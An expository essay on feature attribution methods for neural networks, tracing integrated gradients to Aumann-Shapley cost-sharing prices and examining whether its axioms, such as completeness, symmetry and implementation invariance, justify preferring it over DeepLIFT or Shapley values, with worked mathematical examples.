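# Are the Aumann-Shapley axioms necessary for trustworthy feature attribution? The case of DeepLIFT

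## What does a feature attribution claim, and what would make it trustworthy?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model. A feature is a piece of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence or a letter in a stretch of DNA. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature a number that represents its share of the output. Most people see these numbers as a heatmap laid over the input. A doctor could use one to see which part of a retinal scan influenced a network's grading of an eye disease, and engineers use them to find bugs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a bug they found in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although their neighbours differed, because the architecture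 never fully combined the data on atoms with the data on pairs of atoms.

There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because researchers have not settled what an attribution should measure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found no consensus on the term's meaning and no ground truth to check attributions against, and *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) still describes the field as having lacked a formal problem definition. One response is to write down conditions, called axioms, that any acceptable method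 must meet. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two methods from 2017 whose authors criticised each other's work, are the easiest pair on which to examine whether a method needs to meet them.

### The network as a function

For the purposes of attribution, a neural network is a function F that takes n numbers (the features) and returns one number, for example the score for the label "dog". The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

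Attribution would be close to trivial if F were linear, but even then there are two different things one might want to know. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The next dollar should go into x₂, because its coefficient is almost ten times larger. But if the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, so the ranking flips. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficient a local attribution and the coefficient times the value a global one. Most people who ask for an explanation of a prediction want the global kind.

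A network's gradient at a given input is the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Because a network has no fixed coefficients, the method called gradient times input uses these rates instead, multiplying each by the feature's value. For a linear model, this reproduces the investment calculation exactly.

However, the multiplication implicitly compares the input with zero. Saying that x₁ contributed $105,000 means $105,000 more than if x₁ had been zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient times input always makes this implicit comparison. With integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the user instead supplies a baseline (also called a reference), an input that represents the absence of whatever the user cares about. For images, this is often a black picture.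 For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

Ordinary explanations also depend on a comparison. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than open the window", and that the right answer depends on which is meant. In feature attribution, the baseline sets the alternative, and changing it can change the attribution even when the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Relative to the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 and neither feature could have raised it alone, so giving each half the credit looks fair. Relative to (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so it gets all the credit.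 An attribution of this kind therefore makes a fairly narrow claim about how the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the chosen baseline divides among the features.

### Where the gradient fails

Gradients are cheap to compute and their definition is beyond dispute, so it is fair to ask why anyone needed more. Sundararajan and colleagues answer with a network of one input and one ReLU:

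f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. At the baseline the ReLU outputs 1, so f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0. As x increases, f rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1. After that the ReLU outputs 0, so f stays at 1 and f(2) = 1. The output has gone from 0 to 1, and only x could have changed it. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, which means both methods give no credit to the only feature.

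Researchers call this saturation. It violates Sensitivity(a), which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero score.

Switching off individual features does not solve the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. Both measures therefore assign neither input any importance, though setting both to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Gradient times input can also overstate an input's importance. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. Just above that point, the output is barely above zero, but the slope has jumped from 0 to 1, so the input's score jumps from 0 to slightly more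 than 10 (the bias gets −10, so the scores still sum to the output).

I̶t is worth being careful about what these examples prove.

A slope of zero at x = 2 is accurate as a local attribution, because a small change in x there does not change the output. It is wrong only if read as x's share of the output's rise from 0 to 1. Sensitivity(a) therefore applies to methods meant to divide up a difference in output, and for those it is hard to dispute. It is also a weak condition, because it covers only cases where a single feature changes and requires only a nonzero score, so a score of −40 would pass.

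### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

People who call an attribution trustworthy may have any of three properties in mind, and a method can have one without the others.

The scores may have a definite meaning, so that a reader knows what quantity a score of 0.3 measures. Many methods don't meet this standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular methods specify an algorithm without stating the problem it should solve, which makes them circular because importance is defined as whatever the algorithm computes.

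Or the scores may predict how the output changes when the inputs change. Scores can have a definite meaning without doing this, as in the network with two saturating inputs. By symmetry each input should get one half, and the halves add up to the total rise of 1, so the meaning is clear enough. But the output does not fall at all when one input goes to zero, so a user who expects it to fall by one half will be wrong.

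Finally, the scores may be unaffected by irrelevant facts. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with more parameters than it needs, which can learn different weights from different random starting points and still compute the same function. They think it undesirable for the attributions to differ in that case. This is the most contentious of the three properties, because someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and it isn't obvious that how a network computes its output is one of them.

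### Faithful and plausible

These properties have little to do with whether a heatmap looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation, and who would be better off with no explanation.

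An explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it.

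 By the standard of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a reader's nod of approval is no check at all.

There is evidence that this problem occurs in practice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produce image heatmaps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compare such methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without any model. The heatmaps look good because they follow those outlines. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated classifier from heatmaps that overlapped the decisive region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. People were less accurate at 70 and 55 percent than at 100, while the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Their own ratings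 tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. The heatmaps were artificial, so the study does not rank any real method, but it suggests that users are poor at noticing when an explanation is partly wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always mislead on some input, and a single counterexample should not be enough to reject a method. This matters for DeepLIFT because the best-known argument against it is a counterexample.

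An attribution can describe the model faithfully and still mislead readers about the world. Haufe and colleagues consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure changes with age, so a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and age will receive a score even though it is unrelated to the disease. This limit affects integrated gradients and DeepLIFT equally, because Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical scores on a linear model.

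### Axioms or tests

Researchers can try to show that one method is better than another in two ways. The first is to test the methods, either by removing the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the output drops, or by checking whether the highest scores fall on the object in the picture. The second is to state axioms and prove that a method satisfies them.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because every test they could think of confused faults in the method with faults in the model or the altered data. Deleting pixels produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Checking scores against the outline of the object is also inconclusive. In one of their examples, a cabbage butterfly sitting on a leaf, some of the credit went to the leaf. The method may have been at fault, or the network may really have used leaves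 to recognise butterflies, in which case the method was right to credit the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that axioms rule out faults in the method.

Proofs have an advantage over benchmarks because, as Sarpong and Commey observe, a theorem about a method holds on every dataset, whereas a benchmark result may not carry over to another. If tests cannot isolate a method's faults, that is a reason to want another standard, but it does not settle which axioms the standard should contain. An axiom excludes only the faults it describes. Haufe and colleagues regard conditions like Sensitivity(a) as useful sanity checks that do not amount to a notion of correctness. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) also see axioms as a way around the difficulty of testing, but argue that the usual ones are too restrictive.

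Sundararajan and colleagues built integrated gradients to satisfy their axioms. The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. Economists already knew this formula as the Aumann-Shapley method for sharing costs.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. It then uses fixed rules to propagate these differences from the output to the features in a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient computations.

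On the one-ReLU network, both methods give x a score of 1, the full rise in output, so neither fails because of saturation. Both also aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. DeepLIFT achieves this in standard networks that do not multiply one unit's output by another's. The dispute is over another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. DeepLIFT can violate it, and Sundararajan and colleagues call that a fundamental weakness. Shrikumar and colleagues object that integrated gradients takes more computation and can still give highly misleading results. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores correlate very highly on most of the networks they tried, so it is an open question how much violating implementation invariance should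 reduce trust in DeepLIFT.

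## What do the Aumann-Shapley axioms say, and where do they come from?

The first practical use of the formula behind integrated gradients was to set telephone billing rates. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and bills many small users for it. They wanted rates that were fair and recovered the whole cost. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, report that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal billing.

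A producer makes n goods together, and F(x) is the lowest cost of making the amounts x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Users demand the amounts a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and together have to pay F(a). The task is to set a price per unit for each good. This is hard because the cost of one more unit depends on how much of everything the producer is already making, so a good has no single unit cost to use as its price.

Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, give the example of a firm that makes two goods and has two technologies. Making x₁ units of the first good and x₂ of the second costs 3x₁ + 2x₂ with one technology and x₁ + x₂ + 9 with the other, where 9 is a set-up cost. The firm uses whichever is cheaper for the amounts it needs. For six units of each good, the first technology costs 30 and the second costs 21, so the firm uses the second. An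 obvious price for each good is its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, which here is 1. But selling all twelve units at that price brings in only 12, which leaves 9 unpaid.

The Aumann-Shapley price uses marginal cost too, but averages it over the whole growth of production from nothing to a, with all the amounts growing in proportion:

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(t·a) dt

In the example, the firm uses the technology without a set-up cost until it is making three units of each good, halfway to its final output of six, and then switches. The marginal cost of the first good is therefore 3 for half the growth in output and 1 for the other half, so its price is the average, 2. The price of the second good is the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5. Selling six units of each brings in 12 + 9 = 21.

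Growing everything in proportion is a choice. If the firm made all of the first good before starting on the second, the first would have to pay 15 and the second 6. In the opposite order they would pay 9 and 12. (The averages over the two orders happen to be 12 and 9 again, but averaging over orders does not always agree with the Aumann-Shapley price.)

### Five axioms for prices

The formula comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed that each player in a cooperative game should receive his Shapley value, the average of what he adds to the total over all the orders in which the players could join. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended this value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters much individually, and developed the theory in a 1974 book. To apply the extended value to costs, one treats every tiny unit of every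 good as a player.

Aumann-Shapley prices come from the solution to a game with infinitely many players, but few accountants would accept a price for that reason. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently justified the prices in economic terms. Each pair listed a few properties that a fair price should have and proved that only one procedure has them all. *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey, describes their work as a translation of the original axioms from games to prices.

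Samet and Tauman state five axioms and motivate them with everyday examples. Cost sharing requires the payments to add up to the total cost. Rescaling requires that changing the unit of measurement not change what anyone pays, so the price per ton is a thousand times the price per kilogram. Consistency requires goods that are really the same good to have the same price, such as red and blue cars when a factory's costs depend only on the total number of cars it makes. Additivity requires that when the cost has two components, such as labour and raw materials, the price equal the sum of the prices calculated from each component separately. Positivity rules out negative prices when making more of any good never lowers the cost.

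Two familiar conditions are missing from the list because they follow from it. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, notes that consistency implies symmetry, and that consistency and rescaling together imply that a good with no effect on the cost has a price of zero. Suppose we replace such a good with two goods, one of which counts as 0.3 of a unit of the original and the other as 0.7. Rescaling and consistency then set their prices at 0.3 and 0.7 times the original price. But neither good affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and symmetry makes their prices equal, which is possible only if the original price is zero.

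Samet and Tauman prove that the four axioms other than cost sharing permit any weighted average of the marginal costs along the line from zero to a, including one that puts all the weight on the end point, which is ordinary marginal cost pricing. Multiplying those prices by the quantities gives gradient times input, the method that fails on a saturated network. Gradient times input therefore satisfies four of the five axioms, and only cost sharing, which requires the charges to add up to the total cost, excludes it.

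### The same conditions for networks

In machine learning, the network takes the place of the cost function, feature values replace quantities, and the baseline replaces zero production. A feature's attribution corresponds to a good's total bill. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes cost sharing as the special case in which the baseline is zero, no feature value is negative, and the output never falls when a feature rises. Most networks don't meet these conditions, and their attributions can be negative.

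Let A(x, x′, F) be the list of attributions that a method gives for the network function F at input x with baseline x′, and let Aᵢ be the score of feature i. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state the usual conditions in these terms. Completeness is the cost-sharing axiom under another name:

A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

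Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the model's output. A score of 0.3 means that the feature accounts for 0.3 units of the change in output, and the score's sign shows the direction. Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the output as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums from someone's credit record. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which label came top. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and treat completeness as part of the definition of the attribution problem, since the aim is to divide the whole change in output among the features.

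Linearity corresponds to additivity. For any two models F and G and any numbers α and β,

A(x, x′, αF + βG) = αA(x, x′, F) + βA(x, x′, G)

If a model averages the outputs of several smaller models, its attributions must be the average of theirs. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution already forces a nonlinear function into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function has. This argument is reasonable but weaker than the one for completeness, because linearity relates the attributions of different models, and a person asking about one prediction of one model may never compare models.

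The dummy axiom, which is harder to dispute, requires that Aᵢ = 0 if F never changes when xᵢ changes, whatever the other features are. Suppose a company's lending model ignores a protected characteristic. A method that breaks the dummy axiom could give that characteristic a large score and make the model look discriminatory. Sundararajan and Najmi found this kind of error in a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. One version of the Shapley value, which fills in missing features from their statistical relationship with the known ones, gave those seven nonzero scores.

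Symmetry-preserving applies to two features i and j that can be swapped without ever changing the output. It requires that they receive equal attributions, Aᵢ = Aⱼ, whenever their inputs are equal (xᵢ = xⱼ) and their baselines are equal (x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ). For example, if a model depends only on x₁ + x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, they play the same role, so there is no reason to favour either. This is much weaker than the consistency axiom for cars, which fixes the relative payments even for five red cars and one blue one, because symmetry-preserving applies only when the numbers are equal.

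Implementation invariance means that the attributions depend on the network only through the function F it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network is built. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about the architecture.

The economists had no such axiom because they didn't need one. Samet and Tauman define a price mechanism as a rule that takes a cost function and a list of quantities and returns prices. The rule has no access to how the goods are produced, so two factories with the same cost function get the same prices by definition, whatever machines they contain. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is implicit in cost sharing. In machine learning it has to be stated and defended, because an attribution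 method can use a network's internal structure. The 1982 theorems don't themselves support the condition, since they start from a setting in which no rule could violate it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is the Aumann-Shapley price multiplied by the quantity, with an arbitrary baseline in place of zero:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x. The one-ReLU network has slope 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline 0 to the input 2 and slope 0 for the second half, so its average gradient is one half. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives the score of 1.

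The proof of completeness takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right, so the two are equal. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, by which adding up a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends.

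The same proof works for any smooth path from x′ to x, because only the endpoints matter. Completeness therefore fixes the total credit but not each feature's share.

The other conditions follow from the formula. Linearity holds because gradients and integrals are linear. If F does not depend on a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero everywhere, and so is its score. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients wherever these exist. Sensitivity(a) holds because any feature with xᵢ = x′ᵢ scores zero, so if only one feature has changed, its score must equal the entire change in F by completeness.

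The economists' theorem applies to cost functions with continuous derivatives, but networks with ReLUs have kinks. Integrated gradients still works when its path crosses a kink, because a single point adds nothing to an integral, but not when the path runs along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on the path, so integrated gradients is undefined. Haimanko extends the Aumann-Shapley price to piecewise-linear costs in a way that keeps all five axioms. In this example, symmetry and cost sharing then give each feature one half.

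### A case where reasonable methods disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the choice of path with the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide.

Along the straight line, the features are α and 3α. The smaller is always x₁, so the output is α, and the gradient is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 0).

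The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump, and averages over the possible orders. If x₁ goes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and it rises to 1 only when x₂ follows, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ goes first, x₁ gets it all. The average is (0.5, 0.5). (Sundararajan and Najmi use the input (5, 1) instead and report Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but this is a slip: the same calculation gives one half each.)

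Both answers are complete, and both methods satisfy the linearity, dummy, symmetry-preserving and implementation invariance axioms. Each answer also makes sense. As the two features grow together, x₁ is always the bottleneck and a little more of x₂ would never have helped, which supports giving x₂ a score of 0. But the output would be zero without x₂, so it would be wrong to read that score as meaning the feature could be removed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

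The two methods are more closely related than the example suggests. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method*, obtains Aumann-Shapley prices as the Shapley value of a game in which every unit of every good is a separate player. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same connection for features. The procedure cuts each feature's change into m equal pieces, switches on the pieces in random order, and adds up the credit that each feature's pieces receive. In the min example, x₂ gets one half when m = 1, one third when m = 2, and one quarter when m = 3. As the pieces become finer, a random order raises the two features more nearly in proportion, so x₂ rarely limits the output and its share shrinks towards the zero that integrated gradients gives it.

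The consistency axiom separates integrated gradients from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, which is 36 per unit for both. The Shapley value attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, which is 34 per unit for x₁ and 46 for x₂. If the features counted five red cars and one blue car that differed only in colour, the Shapley value would assign a higher cost to the blue car.

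That would be unfair to whoever bought the blue car, but the problem with it in a network is less clear. Machine learning researchers use a version of the axiom called proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of those values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for attribution. A patient's age and blood pressure are different kinds of quantity, unlike dollars from two investors. The theorems that single out integrated gradients need either proportionality or some other condition in addition to the five that both methods satisfy.

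### Approximate completeness

For most networks, nobody computes the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with an average of the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

The sum is only approximately complete. On the one-ReLU network with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96.

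The usual 20 to 300 steps bring the error within 5 percent, but Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and to add steps if the two are too far apart. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which applies a related method to routes through a network, reports errors below 1 percent even with eight steps, the fewest tested.

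*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, the completeness gap this check measures equals the error in numerically integrating the output's slope along the line. But a small gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are right. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the function f(x₁) − f(x₂), where f is again the one-ReLU network, has exact scores of 1 and −1 when both inputs are 2 and both baselines are 0. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, which add up to the correct total of zero even though each score is off by 20 percent.

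For piecewise-linear networks, one can compute the integral exactly, because the gradient is constant within each linear piece. The method finds where the line crosses from piece to piece and adds up the contributions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) does this for three image classifiers and describes the error of the usual approximation as surprisingly high. The exact calculation takes at most a few seconds on many smaller networks, but some networks have so many pieces along the line that it requires a lot of computation. DeepLIFT has no error of this kind because it computes no integral.

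## Do the axioms single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that almost no method other than integrated gradients satisfies their axioms. Both steps of their argument contain errors. Later papers fixed these errors by adding axioms, but most of the added axioms are easier to reject than the original ones.

The argument is about path methods. These add up gradients as integrated gradients does, but along any route from the baseline to the input. If γ(t) is the point on the route at time t, the score of feature i is

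Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

A path method credits each feature only for the changes in output caused by that feature's own movement from baseline to input. For F = x₁·x₂, suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets all the credit. If both move together along a straight line, each gets half. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) draw the path inside a square, where the area under it is the score of x₁ and the area above it is the score of x₂. Changing the path's shape can therefore give x₁ any share from 0 to 1.

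Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They credited this result to Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) rather than proving it themselves. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

### Routes that double back

Friedman proved his theorem for costs that never fall as production rises, and for methods that never give anyone a negative share. Neither restriction suits networks. When the total change in the output is negative, completeness requires at least one negative score.

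Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed with a counterexample that this difference matters. They use F = x₁·x₂ again, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The two points differ only in x₁, and the output is 0 at both. Along their route, x₂ rises to 1, then x₁ rises to 1, and then x₂ falls back to 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ rises, so x₁ scores 1, and it returns to 0 as x₂ falls, so x₂ scores −1.

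This method satisfies all four axioms, but it is not among the methods in Friedman's theorem, which use only monotone routes, where no feature reverses direction, or averages over such routes. In this example, x₂ would stay fixed on a monotone route, and both features would score 0.

The same detour causes a worse problem with F = x₁·(1 − x₂). Only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input, and the output rises from 0 to 1, yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. These scores satisfy completeness but violate Sensitivity(a). Sundararajan and colleagues remarked that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this holds for monotone paths and not in general.

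The claim may still hold if it covers averages over paths of any shape, since a detour is still a path. But Friedman's theorem does not prove this, and Lundstrom and colleagues left a version of it as a conjecture.

They added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to exclude the detours. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other features, then no feature may receive a negative score. This requirement is hard to object to, since no feature lowers the output. Samet and Tauman's positivity axiom for prices expresses the same idea.

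With the new axiom, Friedman's theorem extends to networks. A smooth model has bounded slopes between baseline and input, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum, so its scores are an average over monotone routes. The linear function's scores are the same on every monotone route, so by linearity we can subtract them and still have an average over monotone routes for the original model.

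Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over monotone routes, with weights that may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model. The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist and the routes do not run along kinks.

Many methods fit this description. The Shapley value is the average over the n! routes that switch one feature at a time, integrated gradients uses only the straight line, and any mixture of the two also qualifies. For x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), these four axioms allow every split of the credit between x₁ and x₂, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

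### Where symmetry has no force

The claim about the straight line fails because the symmetry-preserving axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal baselines and equal inputs. Lerma and Lucas prove that a strictly monotone path must then keep the two features equal throughout. When the baselines or inputs differ, the axiom doesn't constrain the path, so a method can follow the straight line wherever the axiom applies and a curve everywhere else.

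Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example for two features between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If both features change by the same amount, the exponents match and the route is straight. For x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), the route is x₁ = t and x₂ = ½·t^¼, so x₂ rises mostly near the start. The score of x₁ is ∫₀¹ ½·t^¼ dt = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for x₂. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.25. Both methods satisfy every axiom in the 2017 argument.

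Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires two interchangeable features to swap scores when they swap values. This still does not single out one method, because a method can follow a bent path between one particular baseline and input as long as it follows the mirror-image path when the values are swapped.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without a justification. Other researchers have offered justifications. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise that builds up along the straight line. Linearity can then fail, because the method may use different paths for two models and a third path for their average. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can produce flawed attributions,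 and integrate instead along geodesics, which generalise straight lines to curved spaces.

### What it takes to reach integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several theorems that single out integrated gradients. Each theorem relies on at least one axiom that the Shapley value, or some other average over routes, does not satisfy.

One theorem uses affine scale invariance, a version of the economists' rescaling axiom that also covers a change of zero point. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input, the baseline and the model must leave every score the same. Symmetry alone applies only to features with equal baselines and equal inputs, but under this axiom every feature that changes can be rescaled to go from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair, so the features have to rise together, which makes the route a straight line.

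Affine scale invariance is a good requirement for temperatures. It is less clearly justified for pixels, because the proof rescales each feature separately, and nobody has a reason to change the brightness scale of one pixel but not its neighbour's.

The theorem's larger weakness is that it considers only methods with a single monotone route. The Shapley value also satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry, and only this restriction excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction by the computation it saves, which is a good reason to choose a method but has no bearing on which scores are right. Sundararajan and colleagues had similarly argued that, for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following just one of the Shapley value's orders takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also speculated that the images along the way, with only some pixels switched, could distort the scores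 because they are unlike anything in the training data.

Adding proportionality, an axiom about models that depend only on the sum of their features, makes that restriction unnecessary. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, affine scale invariance, linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity together.

Few models just add up their features, but proportionality combined with affine scale invariance also covers weighted sums. If a model computes some function of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores must be in the ratio of w₁x₁ to w₂x₂. Many people already read a logistic regression this way, so proportionality is more attractive for models than its origin in cost sharing suggests.

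Symmetric monotonicity applies when, everywhere between the baseline and the input, model F is no steeper in feature i than model G is in feature j. The score of i under F, per unit of change in i, must then not exceed the score of j under G, per unit of change in j. A feature that does not change must score zero. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, symmetric monotonicity singles out integrated gradients for smooth models. Adding non-decreasing positivity extends the result to ReLU networks.

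Symmetric monotonicity is easy to accept when i and j are the same feature. If one model responds more steeply to blood pressure than another does at every point, a rise in blood pressure should not get a lower score in that model. The Shapley value meets the requirement in this case and fails it only when the comparison is between different features. For (x₁ + x₂)³, the slopes in x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so symmetric monotonicity requires equal scores per unit, but the Shapley value gives unequal ones. A reason to doubt that different features should receive credit at the same rate is therefore also a reason to doubt symmetric monotonicity.

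The remaining theorem starts from a rule for monomials, which are products of powers of the changes in the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this example:

F = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰ · (x₂ − x′₂)

When both features are 2 above their baselines, the output is 2¹⁰⁰ · 2 = 2¹⁰¹, compared with 0 at the baseline. Neither feature can raise the output alone, so whichever changes last gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders, which gives each feature half.

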